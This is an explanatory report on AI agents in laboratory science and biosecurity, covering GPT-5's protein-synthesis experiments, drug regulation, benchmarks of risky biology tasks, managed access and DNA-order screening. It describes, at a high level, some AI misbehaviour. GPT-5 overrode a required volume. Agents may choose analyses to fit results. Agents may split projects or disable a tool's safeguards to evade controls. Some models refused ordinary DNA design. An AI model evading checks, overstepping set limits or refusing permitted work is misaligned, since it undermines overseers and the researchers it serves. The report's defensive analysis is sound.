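OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 in those rounds and 36,000 in the whole project, which lasted six months. The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698.

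It is unclear how much of this saving GPT-5 produced. Smith and colleagues compared their result with another laboratory's published figures for the older mixture and don't report making that mixture on their own equipment. During the project, the staff improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 the paper describing the older mixture. The robots added fixed amounts of DNA and cell extract, both lower than in the older mixture. These two ingredients made up more than 90% of the older mixture's cost, so part of the saving came from settings that GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen.

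The team later found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates across the six rounds. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume, and the staff changed the software to block this. In the other, it converted units wrongly and filled the wells with only two sugars, so no protein formed. A complete failure like this is easy to notice, but an error that lowered the yield by 10% could have passed as an ordinary poor result.

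For some rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the designs. Its scores had no obvious relationship to which mixtures worked best, which is a reason to test an AI reviewer before relying on it. The new mixtures may also work less well for other proteins. When the team tried one mixture on 12 other proteins, only six showed up clearly on a standard test. OpenAI says the approach still needs human oversight for handling materials and improving procedures.

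### Records, plans and replication

A research record needs everything in a hospital agent's log, plus the data version, the code, the instructions and every analysis the agent tried, including those it abandoned. Another scientist can then reproduce a result from the original data. The broker in the hypertension study gave each run an identifier and kept its logs, which is a good start. Each published count should also come with the identifier of the run that produced it.

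The abandoned analyses matter because an agent could run 20 analyses in a morning and report only the last. If there is no real effect and each independent analysis has a 5% chance of finding one by accident, the chance of at least one false finding across all 20 is 64%.

Scientists can prevent an agent from choosing an analysis to fit the results by writing down the main analysis before the agent sees them. A plan for a hypertension study would say which readings, diagnoses and drugs count as hypertension. The team could still change the definition later, but it would have to record the change and report the results under both definitions. Since agents often substitute their own criteria, ordinary software should also compare what the agent ran with the approved plan.

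An important result then needs independent replication. Running the same agent again would reveal some of the inconsistency that Pan and colleagues found, but both runs could share a mistake in the data or the model. Replication by a different team with different patients is a stronger check. Some questions also need an experiment, because existing records can show that two things occur together but usually cannot establish that one causes the other (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

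### Ethics review and a named scientist

An ethics committee normally approves a study's purpose, its risks and its use of people's data. When an agent takes part, the committee also needs to know what the agent can access, where its model runs and who approves each new use. Patients who agreed to genetic research at a hospital may not expect a technology company to receive their records. If the agent later proposes a different study with the same data, the original approval may not cover it.

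A scientist must also take responsibility for the result, since an agent can't correct or retract a paper years later. In *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology*, Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents gather data and draft reports on drug safety in animals, with a source for each part, while the pathologist interprets the findings and takes responsibility for the final version. They suggest starting with early studies that fall outside the formal rules for safety testing.

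The paper draws on a meeting hosted by Histofy, which develops AI for pathology and employs several of its authors. It proposes a plan but does not test it. A pathologist who signs a fluent draft is also open to automation bias, so examining some of the slides first would make the signature more meaningful.

### Rules for medicines

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI used in drug submissions to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, so an agent could choose a false target without coming under the guidance.

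The draft has seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

According to the DiMe Society, a digital medicine group, a model's risk depends on how much it contributes to a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, an agent that looks for liver damage in animal tissue has limited influence if a pathologist also examines every slide. It has much more influence if it decides which slides the pathologist sees, so the company should provide stronger evidence that it works.

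The US health department's website still listed the FDA document as a draft in July 2026. Bilodeau (2026) reported that month in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported that companies and academics were asking the agency to set clear goals and measures for a proposed pilot of AI in early trials.

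In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten guiding principles for AI in drug development. The principles recommend matching controls to risk throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). They do not replace detailed validation rules.

Europe has proposed stricter rules for manufacturing. Its draft Annex 22 would add a section on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, which aim to make every batch of a medicine safe and consistent. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. An agent that decides whether a batch of vaccine is fit for sale would presumably be critical. The European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft would allow language models in non-critical work,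 which might include drafting training material.

The restriction has a sound basis, because manufacturers validate a process by showing that it gives the same result every time, and a language model's results may vary. GMP Publishing reports that many companies and other respondents would prefer rules based on risk. Their argument is strongest where fixed software limits what a model can do. For example, if a model could only recommend rejecting a batch, its mistakes would waste medicine but would not put a bad batch on sale.

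The EMA held a workshop in the summer of 2026 as part of reassessing the restriction. The public consultation had closed in October 2025, and no final version had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft. Existing manufacturing law continues to apply.

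### Does checking slow discovery down?

Every approval takes time, and patients may die while a useful drug waits. An agent that can test thousands of mixtures also loses much of its value if a committee must discuss each one. But faster analysis doesn't by itself produce treatments sooner. False findings use up laboratory capacity, money and trial volunteers, which Tomašev and colleagues argue become the scarce resources as ideas become easy to generate.

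Suppose an agent tests 1,000 possible drug targets, 40 of which are real. Its analysis detects 80% of the real targets and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The table shows the effect of repeating the work on every target it accepts, assuming the same detection and error rates.

| Check | Real targets accepted | False targets accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeat | 32 | 48 | 40% |
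| Independent repeat | 26 | 2 | 91% |
| Repeat that shares the cause of half the false results | 26 | 25 | 50% |

The independent repeat removes 46 false targets but loses six real ones. That is a very good trade if following up a false target would take years of work and a trial in people, but a poor one if it would cost a few dollars. If the agent tested 10,000 targets at the same rates, it would produce 480 false ones, more than most companies could pursue.

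Checking should increase as a finding gets closer to use in patients. Automatic limits and a few samples with known results may be enough for a plate of chemicals that costs little to replace. A finding that will guide a long research programme needs a fixed plan and a repeat by another team. Before anyone gives a new drug to a volunteer, a named scientist should be able to trace the evidence back to the original data.

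## How could the misuse of biology agents be prevented?

Naming a responsible scientist and fixing the analysis plan help against honest mistakes, but they don't stop a user who means harm. An agent that helps design a vaccine could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. No single control would reliably prevent this, so developers, governments and biosecurity groups are putting barriers at the AI model, its training data, the DNA supplier and the laboratory. The main US rule covers orders of synthetic DNA, but it applies only to buyers with federal research money and doesn't take full effect until October 2027.

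### Dual use, and what agents add to it

Knowledge or a tool is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that predicts how readily a new virus will spread helps vaccine developers prepare, but it could also help someone who wants to make a more contagious virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected within hours to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules.

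Much specialist biological software is hard to use, which has been an accidental safeguard against misuse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the tasks users often have to do themselves: choosing a suitable tool, preparing its inputs, writing scripts, interpreting technical results and connecting one tool to the next. An agent like Biomni can do all of this from a request in ordinary language. It can therefore make existing tools usable by less skilled people without discovering anything new.

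The brief treats help for experts as a separate danger. A skilled group might use agents to design or improve something that would otherwise be impractical.

How much an agent helps with misuse depends on who is using it. Chan and colleagues expect people acting alone to gain mainly information and help with problems, but still lack practical skill. An organised group can pool its members' skills and turn the same information into laboratory work. An insider at a research institute already has a laboratory and would pass most identity checks.

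### What ABC-Bench measures

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as agents on three tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models had programming tools and, for two of the tasks, web search. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software graded the results against fixed criteria, giving partial credit.

For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with at least two years of programming experience and either a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. The comparison for each task used results from nine to 13 of them.

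| Task | Models' average scores | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can join into a longer sequence | 70% to 100% | 33% |
| Disguise a sequence from the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders | 39% to 78%, for the four models with a score | 22% |
| Write code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA | 51% to 100% | 20% |

Laboratories join pieces of DNA every day for harmless reasons, but disguising a sequence from suppliers' checks has far fewer legitimate uses, mainly testing those checks. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers suppress this ability in all models and offer the other two abilities depending on who the user is.

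The paper reports that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but only four have a score for evading the checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the request every time, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time. The averages leave out refusals, so they measure what a model can do when it complies, which may be much more than a member of the public would get from it.

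Refusals can also block legitimate research. Three of the Claude models refused more than half of the requests to design ordinary pieces of DNA, which is a standard technique in molecular biology. A researcher who met that many refusals might well switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. In three separate experiments, a robot running the model's code joined the DNA correctly, as sequencing confirmed. A person told the model where the materials were, gave it the instructions from a commercial kit, and passed back any error messages.

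The gap between models and experts probably overstates the models' advantage. All three tasks required code, and some of the experts lost marks through programming errors. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a purpose-built program instead. The tasks also cover only a few steps of a much longer process, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could help someone grow, handle or test a dangerous organism. However, newer models have replaced the ones tested, so current abilities are probably greater.

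### Whether AI helps novices

A benchmark can't show what an untrained person would achieve with an agent's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on this question, in which 77 novices had access to language models and 76 had access to the internet only. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of the process for producing a virus from DNA. Participants had to complete three core tasks to count as a success.

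Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the result is very uncertain. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group managed this task, compared with 63% of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant when participants who dropped out were included.

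AI made a much clearer difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to compare odds, and the accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On a test of virology problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it.

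The two experiments suggest that AI helps more with desk work than with laboratory work, which makes physical checkpoints, such as DNA suppliers, especially valuable. Laboratory robots could reduce the remaining difficulty, because they can do some of the work that novices find hardest. However, the tested models date from 2025, so neither experiment shows what a novice could do with the best agents of December 2026.

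### Managed access

Managed access means deciding who can use a tool based on its risk and on each user's verified identity and purpose. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a detailed version for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework has four risk levels and two kinds of access: downloading the full model and using it through a hosted service. People who download the model can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. With a hosted service, the host keeps the model and can monitor requests for unusual patterns and cut off access.

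| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Handles DNA or proteins from many species, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
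| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new laboratory data on what their variants do | The same users, if a specific project requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to use it |

A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello also consider whether the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike any on record, or works across a wide range of organisms.

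The framework suggests different checks for each kind of user:

- To confirm that users are identifiable and legitimate, the host checks an email address or phone number and their link to a relevant institution or group.
- To confirm that they have a reason to use the tool, the host also makes a video call or checks an official identity document, and looks for signs of scientific work such as publications.
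- To confirm a specific project, the host also examines the grant or the institution's oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

Suppose a scientist wants to use the gene-therapy tool in the table. A university email address and a quick check of her department might be enough for the hosted version. To download the model, she would also have to prove her identity, show that she works in the field, and agree not to share it.

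Carter and Butchello assume the tool exists only on a computer, and say a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight. They developed the framework through interviews and a workshop. The framework still needs testing to determine how many impostors its checks would stop.

#### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses a similar approach for a general-purpose model. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model, both released on 9 November. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

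In the NTI framework's terms, Fable is roughly a hosted tool for anyone, and Mythos is one for identifiable users who have a reason to use it. A vaccine laboratory whose legitimate questions kept triggering Fable's safeguards could apply for access to Mythos instead of turning to a less careful developer.

The split has weaknesses. Because the two versions share a model, anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards could reach some of the same abilities without applying. An approved organisation might also employ someone with bad intentions. Lee and colleagues found that an agent can weaken its model's refusals, so a company that builds a biology agent on Fable still has to test the finished product.

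Other developers are also restricting their most capable biology products. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have launched life-science products, and that advanced abilities are increasingly concentrated in managed-access programmes for businesses. This keeps those abilities away from casual users, but it may also make it harder for outside researchers to know what the systems can do.

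### Controls on hazardous data

A biological model learns most of its abilities from data, so another approach is to restrict the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, describes a proposal that Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. They would sort biological datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open, and controls would apply mainly to new data about viruses, especially data from experiments that link a genetic change to how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity.

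There is some evidence that withholding data works. Two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out relevant viral data. But the effect may not last. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and it gained a modest ability of the kind its developers had tried to prevent. Controls on new data could make such retraining harder, but they can't remove data that are already public.

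The approach would be hardest to apply during an outbreak. Scientists around the world would need data on the new virus within days, and the highest levels could restrict exactly those data. A workable system would need to approve users and set emergency rules beforehand.

### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

A harmful design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, which gives those suppliers a chance to stop a dangerous order. Suppliers normally screen an order by comparing its sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they also check who the customer is.

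#### The US policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, replacing a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

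To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

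A buyer who breaks the rules could lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening that its competitors skip.

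*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises expert reactions, reported by *Science*, to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary screening to verification, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but considers the 50-nucleotide threshold a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can alter DNA without ordering it and that many older benchtop machines remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require it.

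#### The bills before Congress

Two bipartisan bills would put screening into law. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. The other bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House on 31 August and was still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

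Neither bill had passed when NTI reviewed them on 12 November. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American synthetic DNA companies. AI companies have an interest in placing some of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry. The DNA companies would bear that burden, but a universal rule would protect responsible suppliers from cheaper rivals that don't screen.

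*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that a US law may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

#### Sequences that match nothing on the list

Comparing orders with known threats may miss sequences made with AI design tools that work like a known toxin but look different. Teran reports concern that S. 3741 relies too heavily on matching sequences, and calls for screening that also predicts what a sequence would do. The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites tests in which upgraded screening software caught some redesigned sequences, so the software can be improved, but it will need continued upgrades.

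NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing how they work. A supplier could use the mark to recognise a design's origin, but only if the design came from a tool that adds it. People planning harm would have good reason to choose a tool that doesn't.

### Checks at automated laboratories

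Some laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet and have robots do the experiments. The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that these cloud laboratories could further reduce the expertise a user needs. This matters because most participants in the novice experiment failed at the practical work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people did by hand.

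Automated laboratories have received less detailed attention than DNA suppliers, but the same principles could apply. Their operators could verify each customer, ask what an experiment is for and record who sent every instruction. Software could check each request against a list of permitted materials before any robot carries it out, much as it did in Ginkgo's experiments with GPT-5. A biosafety specialist could review anything unusual.

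The operator would need to review a customer's experiments as a set, because one step may look harmless on its own. A laboratory that receives only coded samples and short instructions can't judge the purpose of the work, so it could reasonably refuse jobs that the customer won't explain.

### When an agent combines several tools

Most of these controls apply to one tool, dataset or order at a time, so an agent can evade them by dividing a project among many services. It might use one program to predict a protein's shape, another to redesign the protein and a third to plan how to make it. Each provider would see an ordinary scientific request, and only someone who saw all the requests together would have a chance of recognising their purpose.

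The Frontier Model Forum's brief identifies other ways agents weaken rules for single tools. An agent may be able to find an unrestricted substitute for a restricted tool, or rebuild part of it from published papers and open software. Experiments by the research organisation RAND suggest that an agent may also ignore or disable a safeguard inside a tool. An agent could therefore reproduce some of what a tool does even if the tool's developer carefully follows the managed-access framework.

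The brief recommends protection at every layer, including the language model, the software that turns it into an agent, the biological tools and the services they run on. Monitoring should cover the agent's tool calls, code and use of data over the whole task, because a single question and answer may reveal little. For riskier work, the developer could require extra authorisation and human review.

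This advice is sensible but preliminary. The brief draws on conversations with experts, many of its warnings concern what agents "may" do, and it doesn't measure how well the recommended monitoring works. A company that monitors the whole task also sees much more of a scientist's unpublished research, so universities and drug companies will want limits on who can read those records and how long they are kept.

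### Objections to the controls

#### The burden on legitimate researchers

Almost everyone who uses these tools has a legitimate purpose, so honest researchers will bear most of the burden of any check. Esvelt expects the DNA policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Small laboratories that build AI tools would have to pay for hosting, legal advice and staff to check applicants.

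Checks on legitimacy can also favour rich institutions. A scientist at a new institute in Kenya may do valuable work on local diseases but have no well-known employer, few publications and no grant in her own name. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason. One wanted a person to judge applications instead of automated checks, and another participant stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello argue that hosted tools can widen access because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the software, but this is true only if the host approves their applications and keeps the service running.

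Academic incentives are another obstacle. The University of Virginia essay points out that promotion committees reward openly shared code and models but rarely give credit for a carefully managed release. Funders could help by paying for hosting and counting such a release as a full scientific contribution.

#### Models that anyone can download

A gatekeeper can't control a model that is already on thousands of computers. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined some of the tools closely, and 61.5% of those they judged potentially dangerous were fully open. They found no link between how much a tool could assist misuse and how tightly its developer restricted it.

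General language models with downloadable weights add to the problem. The two tested in ABC-Bench, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, beat the experts' average on every task and rarely refused. Restricting Mythos does not limit access to these models, but it can delay access to the most advanced abilities. This gives DNA suppliers and health agencies time to prepare before open models have the same abilities.

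#### Disputed evidence of danger

Some researchers doubt that AI adds much real-world risk. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 improved answers to questions about biological threats at most slightly over the internet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, attack plans from teams with language models were not significantly more workable than plans from teams without them. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation.

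Others think such studies understate the danger. The early studies tested much weaker models, and one later analysis argues that practical laboratory skill is less of a barrier than people assume. A small experiment can also easily miss a rare success, and one success could be enough to cause an epidemic.

The evidence supports controls on only the few biology tools that could contribute most to a catastrophe. Under the NTI framework, a tool that predicts ordinary protein interactions would remain open to everyone. A short delay for someone who wants to download a model of dangerous pathogens seems minor compared with a catastrophe.

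### How partial barriers can work together

Each of these controls will sometimes fail, but a person planning harm may have to get past several. Suppose a model's safeguards stop half of all attempts, access checks on specialist tools stop half of the rest, and DNA screening stops 80% of those that remain. Then 5% of attempts would get past all three. Someone who used open models and open tools would face only the DNA screening, and 20% of those attempts would get the DNA.

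The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. Someone skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next, so the combined protection would be weaker than calculated. Barriers can also expose the people they block. Under the new US policy, verified screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so an unsuccessful attempt could start an investigation.

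Physical checkpoints matter most when the software is beyond anyone's control, because a downloaded model still can't supply DNA or a laboratory. Extending screening to private buyers in the US would therefore close an important gap, even though it wouldn't cover every way of altering an organism. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would limit the harm if someone got past every barrier and would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.
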